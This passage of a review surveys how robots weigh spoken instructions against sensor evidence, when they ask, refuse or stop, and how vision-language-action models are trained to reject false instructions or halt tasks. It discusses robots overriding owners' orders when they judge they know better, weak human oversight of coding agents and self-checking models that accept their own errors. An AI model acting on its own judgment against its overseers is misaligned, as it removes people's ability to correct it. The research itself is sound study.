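Here γ is the probability that the statement is false. It depends on the speaker's general false-report rate f, the number H of statements the speaker could have made, and the probability q of hearing this one if it were true, given what the robot already believes:

γ = (f / H) / (f / H + (1 − f) · q)

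With f = 0.2 and H = 10, a statement that fits the robot's belief moderately well (q = 0.3) has an 8% chance of being false, while one that fits poorly (q = 0.02) has a 56% chance. In the second case, the robot keeps most of its old belief, and later readings can still bring it back to the right place. Keeping only the most likely explanation prevents this recovery, and the success rate fell to 5 in 20.

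The formula also makes the robot discount true corrections, because an accurate statement looks improbable when the robot's own belief is wrong. In an example from Wakayama and Ahmed, the robot rated a correct statement as more likely to be false than an incorrect one that matched its belief. They also varied the gap between the astronaut's real false-report rate and the rate the rover assumed. Assuming too few false reports lowered the success rate, while assuming too many did little harm unless half of the statements were false.

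An alternative to making the measurement is to ask a large language model how probable each location is. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language as a Sensor*, using sentences such as "I left my backpack on the table". They compared general models with a smaller network they had trained to estimate its uncertainty accurately, and fused each one's estimate with the same camera data. They measured information gain, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the robot gives the true location and the probability a uniform guess would give it. A gain of zero is no better than guessing, and −1.85 means the true location gets about a sixth of the probability it would get from a uniform guess.

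| Source of the language estimate | Gain, camera saw the object (44 runs) | Probability on the object, same runs | Gain, camera never saw it (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, camera only | −0.60 | 0.6% | −5.20 |
| Language model, one step | −6.22 | 9.5% | −1.15 |
| Language model, landmark first and then position | −1.85 | 13.0% | −2.93 |
| Vision-language model, landmark first and then position | −2.26 | 4.6% | −4.89 |
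| Network trained for accurate uncertainty | 3.77 | 22.3% | 1.65 |

Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot with one of the general models would have been better off ignoring language, but this holds only for the first column of results. The same models put more probability on the object than the camera alone did. When the camera never saw the object, their average gain was also better, though over only ten runs. The measures differ because the logarithm heavily penalizes confident mistakes. These mistakes matter most for a robot that acts on its belief. When a general model was wrong, it left almost no probability on the true location, and later camera observations could not easily restore it.

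### A goal is not a measurement

In all of these studies, the person was reporting where something was. The likelihood p(s | x) is the probability of the words s if the world is in state x. For a report, it depends on x because people try to report what is true. An instruction mostly expresses what the speaker wants to become true. For example, "Put the kettle on the shelf" makes sense only when the kettle isn't on the shelf.

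Treating the goal as a sensor reading leads to absurd results. If three sensors show the kettle on the table and the instruction is to put it on the shelf, a majority vote leaves it on the table. Voting this way would defeat every instruction to change anything. Averaging also fails, because the midpoint between the table and the shelf is in mid-air. Several people can vote on where the kettle should go, but they are voting to choose a goal rather than to estimate where the kettle is.

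An instruction is evidence about the speaker's wishes, and Bayes' rule can handle that evidence. Naveen and colleagues mention QuickLAP, a method for driving agents that uses language as evidence about the reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. But a force sensor doesn't measure wishes, so it can't confirm or contradict this evidence. The robot needs one estimate of what the person wants and another of the state of the world, and it can fuse camera and force readings only in the second. The two estimates can still inform each other, as when a table with only black bowls suggests that the speaker misspoke.

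The robot also has to extract the premise from the instruction before it can fuse it with sensor readings. Sitdhipol and colleagues used a language model to turn each sentence into an object, a relation and a landmark, and it was right 97.7% of the time. However, their sentences were plain reports. In "put the empty kettle on the shelf", the only claim is the adjective "empty", and the speaker may have given it little thought. A false-report rate measured on deliberate reports would probably be too low for a claim like this.

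### One speaker and one sensor

As with the 737 MAX's two sensors, a disagreement between one speaker and one sensor doesn't show which to reject. The Bayesian calculation uses their error rates to decide, but a vote would be tied. Giving the speaker two votes because people are usually right would make the speaker always win.

A person's error rates are also harder to estimate than a sensor's because they change. Someone who filled the kettle a minute ago is a better source than someone who last saw it at breakfast. Wakayama and Ahmed note that the false-report rate will differ from person to person, and their simulated astronaut made twice as many errors with the drone's shaky pictures as with the rover's. People also adapt to the robot. If it refuses to lift full kettles, a person in a hurry may learn to call every kettle empty, and an error rate measured before that change will no longer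 apply.

The speaker and the sensor can also be wrong for the same reason. Naveen and colleagues explicitly assume that statements and camera observations are independent given the true location. Poor light breaks this assumption because it can make a cream bowl look white to both a person and a camera. The assumption also fails when the person is looking through the robot's own camera, as in the traffic-cone search and part of the Mars simulation. A smear on the lens would then affect both sources, and the robot would count their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

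Repetition has the same effect. Suppose the robot asks, "Are you sure it's empty?" and the speaker, who hasn't looked again, says yes. A program that treats the answer as new evidence multiplies by 0.95 and 0.10 a second time, and the probability that the kettle is empty rises from 16% to 65%, even though the answer added no information about the kettle. Reading a drifted sensor twice would cause the same error in the other direction.

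### Asking the model to check itself

Querying the robot's own model a second time does not give an engineer an independent channel, because both answers come from the same weights and the same picture. If the model mistakenly planned to lift a kettle as though it were empty, whatever caused that mistake is still present when the engineer prompts it to check whether the kettle is empty.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested this kind of self-checking with six vision-language models on questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after allowing for how lenient each model was in general. Models that started afresh without seeing their first answer still repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Medical images are hard,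 and in a side test the models accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images, so 71% is too high an estimate for a robot in a kitchen. The models' preference for their own errors is more worrying for a designer who hopes to use a model as its own second channel.

A different model is better than the same one, but by less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim:

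p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 10% and 5%, independent checkers would both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first checker also accepted every false claim that the second accepted, the figure would be 5%. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts on written claims from the models' internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, these correlations give 2.9% and 2.2%. Using models from different families helps slightly, but both figures are more than four times the rate for independent checkers.

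Adding more models runs into the limit that common-cause failures set for redundant sensors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6, and the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Improvement in the models may not solve this, because according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

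Both of these studies used text, but vision networks seem to have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports that the error correlation between two networks is hard to reduce below 0.5, even with separate training data and different architectures. That finding doesn't cover sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar.

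A policy's own confidence is no substitute for another channel. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robot policies and finds that signals from inside the model are the easiest to obtain, but they describe the model and are only indirect evidence about the task. For example, a network that has lifted many kettles, all of them empty, can be very confident about lifting a full one.

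*RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. In this system, a single model both proposes and checks a robot's movements, which raised success on a real robot from 20.8% to 75.0%. At each step the model makes five proposals, measuring the scene separately for each with a depth camera. Ordinary code then pools the measurements and calculates where each proposal would put the gripper and how far that is from the nearest measured points. The same model, in a new conversation, uses these figures to pick a proposal, without seeing the reasoning behind any of the proposals.

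This works where a plain second opinion often doesn't, for two reasons. The check uses calculated distances, which a persuasive explanation can't change. The errors it removes are also largely random, since Liu and colleagues found that the model often chose different actions when asked repeatedly about the same situation. If each proposal is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of five is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 99% for p = 0.6. But if the model mistakes every full kettle for an empty one, p is zero and so is the chance that any of the five is right. All five proposals also rely on the same cameras, which can't detect the water.

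### What would count as a third channel

A third channel for the kettle must measure whether there is water in it and stay accurate when the speaker and the force sensor are wrong. A float switch inside the kettle would do this, because it responds to the water's level and not to its weight. A second wrist sensor could be wrong along with the first, because a snagged cable would pull on both. A kitchen scale under the kettle would catch a snag or a drifting wrist sensor, but if the program has the wrong weight for the empty kettle, it will misread the scale just as it misreads the wrist sensor. The float switch's signal should also bypass the robot's neural network. Otherwise it might not affect the network's output, just as the word "white" doesn't.

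Suppose the switch detects water in 95% of full kettles and signals water in 3% of empty ones. A "water" signal would lower the probability that the kettle is empty from the original 16% to 0.6%, and a "no water" signal would raise it to 79%. A simple majority vote would now work too, because the switch would break the tie. A second person could replace the switch if they looked into the kettle themselves instead of repeating what the first speaker told them.

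## When should a robot obey, ask, refuse or stop?

Once a robot has an estimate of how likely a premise is to be false, the right action depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the premise is false, H the cost of acting on it if it is, and q the cost of asking someone who always answers correctly. Acting costs pH on average and asking costs q, so the robot should act without asking only when

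pH < q, or p < q / H

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking a question (H = 100, q = 1), the robot should act only if p is under 1%. Even the most favourable estimate for the kettle, with a float switch signalling no water, was a 21% chance that it was full.

The robot can also refuse. Refusing does harm only if the premise was true, because the person then loses a task that the robot could have done. If that loss is D, the expected loss from refusing is (1 − p)D. With D = 5, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1% and 80%, and refusing has the lowest above 80%. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz derived two thresholds of this kind for an email assistant that could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment, or open the calendar without asking. In practice, a refusal that includes the reason ("the kettle seems to be full")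 works much like a question, because the person can correct the robot.

A 1% threshold is hard to apply because it requires a very accurate estimate of p. Even if 300 similar premises have all turned out to be true, an engineer can be only 95% confident that p is below 1%.

### When the answer is slow or wrong

Suppose the person wrongly confirms a share e of false premises, and waiting for the answer adds a cost w. Asking then costs q + w + epH, and the robot should act without asking only when

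p < (q + w) / ((1 − e)H)

| Situation (H = 100, q = 1) | Act without asking if p is below |
|---|---|
| The answer is prompt and always right | 1% |
| The person confirms 20% of false premises | 1.25% |
| The person confirms 83% of false premises | 5.9% |
| The person confirms 95% of false premises | 20% |
| The answer is right, but waiting costs 20 | 21% |

Careless answers change the threshold a lot, while occasional mistakes hardly affect it. The two high error rates in the table come from people supervising coding agents. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, people blocked roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They missed most of the dangerous commands from the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in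 Claude Code*, although most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. People may pay more attention to a robot holding a kettle than to a line of code.

A higher threshold for asking doesn't make acting any safer. If the premise has a 10% chance of being false (p) and the person confirms 95% of false premises, the expected loss is 10 for acting, 10.5 for asking and 4.5 for refusing. The robot should refuse, because a "yes" from this person is almost no evidence that the premise is true.

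People may also answer less carefully after each unnecessary question, and q should reflect this. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot's penalty for asking is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. This spaces out the questions, but the robot may not ask about the second of two real problems that occur close together.

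Waiting for an answer is dangerous when the robot is holding a pan of smoking oil. It could put the pan down before asking, or ask earlier. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several software agents that share one person's attention in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* They found that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. A robot could ask about the kettle while it is still clearing the shelf.

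A robot may learn more from another sensor than from asking a person. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failed grasps with known causes, such as a weak grip or a heavy object. A classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from force data, but no image classifier got above 55%. Part of this gap comes from the simulator, whose images don't show grip force or weight.

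Pathak and Krishna then gave six open vision-language models the choice between acting on their own diagnosis and asking a simulated person, who was right 80% of the time, vague 15% and wrong 5%. A wrong repair carried a penalty of 10 and a question a penalty of 3. With those penalties, a robot should ask if its own diagnoses are right less than 59% of the time. If the penalty for a question is 1, that figure rises to 82%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask. The models didn't respond to these penalties. Three of them asked every time, whatever the stated penalty, and another asked in only 19 to 29% of cases. Their stated confidence didn't help determine when to ask either, as one model gave 50% for every failed grasp and another gave 100%. They conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated penalties. An engineer could write that rule in a few lines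 of code.

Even a correct answer may not help. One model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% when the simulated person described what a bystander would have seen ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers") instead of naming the cause.

### Conditions for accepting an instruction

A robot may also have reasons to refuse other than a false premise. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

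| Condition | What the robot checks | Example of a reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do the task? | It has never learned to descale a kettle |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | Its gripper is broken |
| Priority and timing | Can it do the task now? | It is carrying a hot pan |
| Social role and obligation | Does the speaker's role oblige it to obey? | A visitor asks it to open the medicine cabinet |
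| Permissibility | Would the task break a rule? | Closing the drawer would crush someone's fingers |

Briggs and Scheutz built part of this decision into a small humanoid robot. Its program looks for a known way to do the task, checks the speaker's role and the safety rules, and gives a reason if any check fails. Because the role check is separate from the others, an instruction the robot can't carry out still fails, whatever the speaker's role.

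None of the five conditions requires the instruction's premises to be true. The robot might know how to put the "empty" kettle on the shelf, be able to do it and be obliged to, and its safety rules might not mention kettles. An instruction involving a missing white bowl would probably fail the capacity check, but the kettle instruction would pass all five even though the kettle is full. A designer would need to add a sixth condition that the premises are true, with a threshold like the one above because premises can be more or less probable.

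In one demonstration, a person tells a robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot refuses because its sonar detects no support ahead. The person says, "I will catch you," and the robot walks. The promise changes what the robot can expect to happen after it falls, which no sensor can measure, so it doesn't contradict the sonar reading. But the robot can't check whether the speaker is able to catch it or intends to. Relying on the promise may be acceptable when only the robot is at risk and its owner is speaking, but it would be dangerous if the robot might hit somebody else.

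### Should a robot ever know better?

A robot that obeys every order can't do better than the person giving the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an alternative that learns what the person wants and acts on that. In their model, the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the robot doesn't. The person gives an order in each round, usually but not always the best one. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes whichever action suits them best. Its advantage over an obedient robot is

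Δ = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is right and it makes the best use of the evidence, Δ is never negative. It stays at zero only if the person always gives the best order. For example, someone who has asked for tea on 50 mornings might say "coffee" by mistake, and a robot that brings tea anyway will usually be right. The more mistakes a person makes, the larger Δ can eventually become, but the robot learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

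This result can reverse if the robot's model of the person is wrong. The person may want coffee because they slept badly, but a robot whose model leaves out tiredness will confidently bring tea. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than an obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than an obedient robot.

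Milli and colleagues therefore recommend robots that lean towards obedience for now but can eventually decide when to follow orders. In one safeguard they tested, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each order on its own. If the model often couldn't, the robot kept obeying. This removed much of the loss caused by features missing from the model.

The argument for obedience is stronger in practice than in the model, because a household robot's knowledge of its owner will always be incomplete. Obedience also lets the owner correct the robot when it is wrong. However, a totally obedient self-driving car would let a child switch it to manual mode by accident. Milli and colleagues point out that the car should prevent this but still let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow.

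Their result doesn't easily apply to orders based on false premises. In the model, the person's mistakes are random and average out over many orders. A person who wrongly believes that the kettle is empty will make the same mistake every time, and the robot could wrongly infer that this person wants full kettles put on flimsy shelves. The robot in the model also can't ask questions, though asking is often better than guessing when an order conflicts with what the robot has learned.

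### Calibrating when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, offer a way to decide when to ask without trusting a model's stated confidence. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, writes four possible next steps, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives each option a probability.
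2. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the right option in each. The score of a scenario is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate ε, say 15%, and sort the scores. The cutoff is the score in position (400 + 1) × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option whose score would be at or below the cutoff. If one option is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

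If the cutoff is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. Told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, a model might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one. The robot keeps both options, so it asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.10, it would use the plastic bowl without asking.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a bad model produces larger sets and more questions. Ren and colleagues also tighten the cutoff slightly so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for the particular 400 examples they collected.

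The 85% is an average over scenarios, so a robot that nearly always succeeds with common requests could meet it while nearly always failing with rare ones. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, whether the robot misplaces an apple or puts a metal bowl in a microwave, so it doesn't replace the cost threshold.

When instructions conflict with the scene, the assumptions behind Ren and colleagues' method matter more than its success rate. They assume that the text describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and that the person answers faithfully. In an office kitchen test, the robot could not always carry out its chosen steps. It chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and in a food-sorting test with several steps it asked at least once in 92%. People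 who get that many questions may not keep answering carefully. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses this problem with questions designed to be easier to answer.

Later methods drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) sample ten movements from the robot's policy, predict what each would lead to and describe the results in words. A vision-language model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several options remain after calibration, the robot asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide the arm. A request for a white bowl could lead the robot to ask for this guidance, provided that the predictions and descriptions are accurate and the descriptions mention the colour.

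*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, which uses failures of the whole task to calibrate the threshold at which a robot asks for help. The researchers run the robot with many candidate thresholds and keep those with few enough failures to show that the true failure rate is probably below the target. From these, they choose the threshold at which the robot asks least often. On the LIBERO benchmark, the method reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings, but the targets were only 35 to 80%. Depending on the model, the robot asked at an average of 21 to 49% of its decision points, and another trained policy answered instead of a person. The threshold also needs recalibrating whenever the robot adds new examples to its memory.

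*INSIGHT* (2025) finds conformal prediction inadequate for VLAs and reports better results from a network trained to use the uncertainty of a VLA's outputs over time to recognise when the robot needs help. Either approach can miss a false premise if the policy barely responds to the instruction's wording. Calibration can reveal this problem only if the examples include false premises.

### "Stop" and "go on"

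Some commands are too urgent for questions. "Stop" sets a goal and needs no premise, so no sensor reading can contradict it. "Go on" takes for granted that nobody is in the way. A designer could therefore treat the two differently:

| Spoken command | Sensors detect nobody | Sensors detect a person |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Stop | Stop |
| "Go on" | Move | Stay still |

This rule makes sense because ignoring a justified "stop" is worse than stopping needlessly. If it is 100 times as bad, the robot should stop whenever there is more than about a 1% chance that the speaker has noticed something the sensors missed. The robot needs much stronger evidence to obey "go on". Suppose that 90% of its detections of a person are correct, and that the speaker says "go on" whenever the way is clear and 5% of the time when it isn't. After a "go on", there is still a 31% chance that someone is there. A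 fixed rule also prevents a persuasive speaker from talking the robot into moving, as one did with "I will catch you".

Anyone, including a child, should be able to stop the robot, but restarting it may be limited to authorized people. The drawback is that a prankster or speech from a television can interrupt the work.

The rule fails when stopping is itself dangerous. A robot that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, a car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train, and some legged robots fall over when stopped. For each task, the designer has to decide what "stop" should do, such as opening the gripper or setting down the load. However, these exceptions should be few and short, because any movement allowed after "stop" can also go wrong.

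A faulty detector can cause both needless stops and unsafe movement. If it mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the robot stays still however often the speaker says "go on". People who meet this every day may cover the sensor or switch it off, which is worse than an occasional wrong override. Moving the coat would solve the problem, and a different kind of sensor might. Otherwise, an authorised person could inspect the area and reset the robot at a control panel. If the detector misses a real person, the robot moves when told to "go on", and that person's safety depends on the speaker, who may have come to rely on the detector and not be looking.

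## Can a robot model be trained to reject a false instruction?

Researchers have trained robot models that reject nearly every false instruction in a test, but the test instructions were usually constructed in the same way as the training instructions. Most of the studies also don't report how often the model refuses a valid instruction. Training a robot to refuse a false instruction at the outset may not make it stop a task it has already started.

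Training is worth trying because prompting has failed. In tests by Hou and colleagues, a sentence asking VLAs to check the premises did not help. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six VLAs an empty instruction in LIBERO's Goal suite. All six moved in every run, and π0.5 completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 94% of its runs. When the researchers put "if no task is given do not move" in front of empty and meaningless instructions, none of the six ever stayed still. They trace the problem to the training demonstrations, which never show a case where standing still is correct. Some developers also delete the steps in which the robot isn't moving.

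### Teaching a model to stand still

Jang and colleagues then added the missing examples. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations and replaced 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. For those examples, the correct output was no arm movement. They trained three copies that differed only in their random seed.

In 1,800 runs with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions, none of the three copies completed a task, whereas a model trained without the replacements did so in 60.5% to 63.0% of runs. The copies still completed tasks when given valid instructions. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, all three started moving every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of runs, about the same as without the extra training. They had learned to recognise inputs that don't look like tasks, so they didn't reject an ordinary-looking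 request for a missing white bowl.

The copies didn't reliably stand still either, although all three would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only completed tasks. They output tiny movements, which added up over the 300 steps of a run. If five centimetres of drift counts as moving, one copy stayed in place in at least 87.5% of runs for every type of meaningless input, while another did so in only 1% of runs for one type.

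### Answering with a correction

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a model on false instructions that do look like tasks. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act, starts from LLARVA, a VLA that takes a camera image, recent joint positions and a templated prompt containing the task. They took recordings from RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and rewrote some of the instructions in two ways:

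- **Plausible but false.** The instruction names an object from a related task, such as "close the blue safe" when the scene has only a jar. The model learns to answer that it can't see a safe and to ask whether the user means the jar.
- **Absurd.** For "open the top elephant", the model learns to answer that there is no elephant and to end the exchange.

About 20% of the training episodes contained an absurd instruction. Another 65% or so had a plausible but false instruction inserted into a tenth of their steps, so the training also covered false premises that appear partway through a task.

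In the test, the model first produced a written answer, which a program classified as accepting the instruction or objecting to it. The program ran the predicted joint movements only if the model accepted. Because the program stopped the arm when the model objected, the test doesn't show whether the movement outputs would have stopped without it.

The paper reports that the method improved false-premise detection by 97.56% "over baselines" and successful responses in false-premise scenarios by 50.78%. Both are gains in percentage points over a single baseline, LLARVA trained only on valid instructions. That baseline detected 0% of the false premises, which is unsurprising since nobody had taught it to object. The second figure isn't specific to false premises. It matches the average of the gain in detection and the gain in success on valid instructions, which rose from 38.67% to 42.67%:

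(97.56 + 4.00) / 2 = 50.78

The rise on valid instructions is small enough to be chance, so nearly all of the 50.78 comes from better detection of false instructions, which makes up half the score. The average can also hide a complete failure to carry out valid instructions. In the jar-closing task, the model scored 50% overall by detecting every false instruction, but it never closed a jar.

The abstract of Hsieh and colleagues' paper in the ACL Anthology, the publisher's online library, gives lower gains of 58.89% and 27.89%. These figures may come from an earlier version, since the same formula would produce 27.89 if success on valid instructions had fallen by about three points, and the paper's text mentions a "slight drop". The per-task results support the higher detection figure. The model detected every plausible false premise in all nine tasks. It also detected every absurd one in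 seven tasks and 80% of them in the other two.

It is less clear whether the model checked the instructions against the image. Only one of the nine tasks involves closing anything, so a model could learn that "close" goes with "jar" and reject "close the blue safe" without looking at the image. The absurd instructions are even easier to reject from the words alone. To rule this out, researchers would need to use the same instruction in scenes where it is true and scenes where it is false.

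### A refusal token that stops the arm

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects refusal to movement inside the model. A vision-language model takes the image and the instruction and produces a short reply that ends in either an "act" token or a "reject" token. If the reply ends in "act", the model passes its vector for that token to a separate movement policy as the goal. If it ends in "reject", the policy receives a vector of zeros, which is meant to stop it. This link is tighter than the one in Instruct-Verify-and-Act because no program has to interpret the reply.

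The training and test instructions come from RAMA, a benchmark of 14,412 defective instructions for a simulated desk called CALVIN. It covers six kinds of defect: colours or textures not found in the scene, shapes or sizes not found there, absent objects, movements the arm can't make, dangerous requests, and nonsense. For the first four, a program swapped words in existing instructions, so "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block". GPT-4o wrote the other two kinds. Song and colleagues kept only 159 for testing, 18 to 40 of each kind.

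Each test run begins with a defective instruction, followed by five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The defective instruction doesn't count towards the score, so the benchmark measures how much it disrupts the valid tasks. In one run, a comparison model was asked for an orange block that didn't exist, and put the red one in a cabinet. It then failed the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

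The table compares scores with and without the defective instruction. The second system uses GPT-4o to screen instructions for the same type of movement policy that RationalVLA builds on.

| System | First valid task completed, no defective instruction | First valid task completed after one | Average tasks completed (of 5), no defective instruction | Average after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 65.2% | 43.7% | 1.42 | 0.88 |
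| GPT-4o and movement policy | 65.2% | 64.3% | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA is clearly the best system, mostly because it handles unfamiliar wording better, not because it rejects more. Its lead over the GPT-4o system was 1.06 tasks without a defective instruction and 0.96 with one. The defective instruction lowered RationalVLA's score by 0.22 tasks and the GPT-4o system's by 0.12. The GPT-4o system's scores without a defective instruction are those of the movement policy alone, which assumes that GPT-4o would let every valid instruction through. If it rejected some, its drop would be smaller than 0.12.

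The same is true of the tests on a real arm. When a valid task followed a defective one, RationalVLA succeeded in 80.0% of attempts and the GPT-4o system in 8.3%. But the valid tasks were worded very strangely ("Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" meant lifting a watermelon), and the GPT-4o system succeeded in only 16.7% of attempts on similar tasks with no defective instruction.

### Searching before concluding that something is missing

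A camera above a table can show that there is no white bowl, but a robot sent to fetch a plate from the kitchen has to go there and look. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this second case by adapting an existing set of navigation instructions for scanned buildings. A language model replaced the target in each instruction with a plausible object, and a detector searched every view of the room to confirm that the object was absent. Each false instruction is paired with a valid one that has the same starting point and room, and the robot must finish by reporting "found" or "not found". The main test uses 718 pairs, in buildings the models hadn't been trained on.

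Adding a "not found" option to an ordinary navigation model can lead to premature abstention, where the robot gives up before searching properly. Su and colleagues attribute this to learning from example searches. There are many reasonable routes through a room, and the examples don't mark when a search is complete. The model can therefore learn that searches sometimes end in "not found" without learning how much searching justifies that answer.

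A short calculation shows how much is needed. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which people misremembered an object's location about once in seven trials. Suppose that the object is therefore in the named room with probability 6/7, that it is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, and that the robot never overlooks something in view. If the robot has seen a share c of the room without finding the object, then

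p(object is in the room) = 6(1 − c) / (6(1 − c) + 1)

After seeing 70% of the room without finding the object, the robot should still think it 64% likely that the object is there. To be 90% sure that the object is absent, the robot has to see more than 98% of the room.

DUET, the navigation model that Su and colleagues retrained with a "not found" option, saw an average of 69.5% of the objects in the room, compared with 82.1% for their own system, ROAM. ROAM uses a version of DUET only to reach the right room. A language model then directs the search, using image captions, an object detector and an estimate of how much open floor lies in each direction. It reports "found" when the detector is confident enough, and should report "not found" only when it has nowhere left to look or has used up its search budget.

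| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Correct once in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with "not found" added | 53.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 41.4% | 66% |

The last column is the second percentage divided by the first. Half of the instructions are false, so a robot that always reported "not found" would be correct about 50% of the time. ROAM's decisions are better than that but only slightly better than DUET's. Much of ROAM's advantage over DUET comes from reaching the room more often.

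Su and colleagues rank the systems by a stricter score. It is zero if the robot misses the room or decides wrongly, and otherwise

score = share of objects seen × min(p/r, r/p)

where p is the distance the robot searched and r is the length of a reference search. Searching half the reference distance or twice that distance halves the score. ROAM with GPT-3.5 averaged 6.1%, compared with 4.2% for DUET. The GPT-4o version scored only 5.6% despite making more correct decisions, because it wandered further. The formula discourages giving up early, but it also penalises a robot that enters the kitchen, sees the requested plate and stops, since that robot has seen few of the other objects.

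ROAM sometimes reported "not found" when the object was there. In 55.7% of these cases the robot had not reached the right room, in 31.0% it had trouble recognising the object, and in the rest it searched badly. Su and colleagues don't say how often ROAM made these false reports.

### Stopping a task that has already begun

In the kettle example, the robot finds evidence against the premise only once it is holding the kettle, when a refusal learned for the start of a task may not help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested this by training OpenVLA-OFT to withhold one task at a time, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, while keeping its other skills. The withheld tasks were possible and the instructions contained no false premises, so the study tested stopping rather than conflict detection.

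The SAFI method takes recordings of the withheld task, keeps the images and the instruction, and replaces every movement with a command to hold the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The model trains on these altered recordings together with normal recordings of the tasks it should still perform.

In the test, the original model began the withheld task and the retrained model took over, either ten steps after the gripper started to close or halfway between that point and completion. A normal test can't measure how a model behaves in these later states if it refuses at the start. The idea came from language models, some of which refuse a harmful request but will continue a harmful answer once someone supplies its opening words.

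The table shows results for three tasks in the Goal suite. An incident means the robot dropped an object or made another one fall. Gradient ascent pushes the model away from the recorded movements, and refusal training trains the model to return the arm to its home position.

| Training | Withheld task completed from the start | Withheld task completed after takeover | Incidents after takeover | Other tasks completed |
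|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.2% | 4.2% | 94.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training | 0.0% | 33.3% | 12.1% | 94.4% |
| SAFI | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

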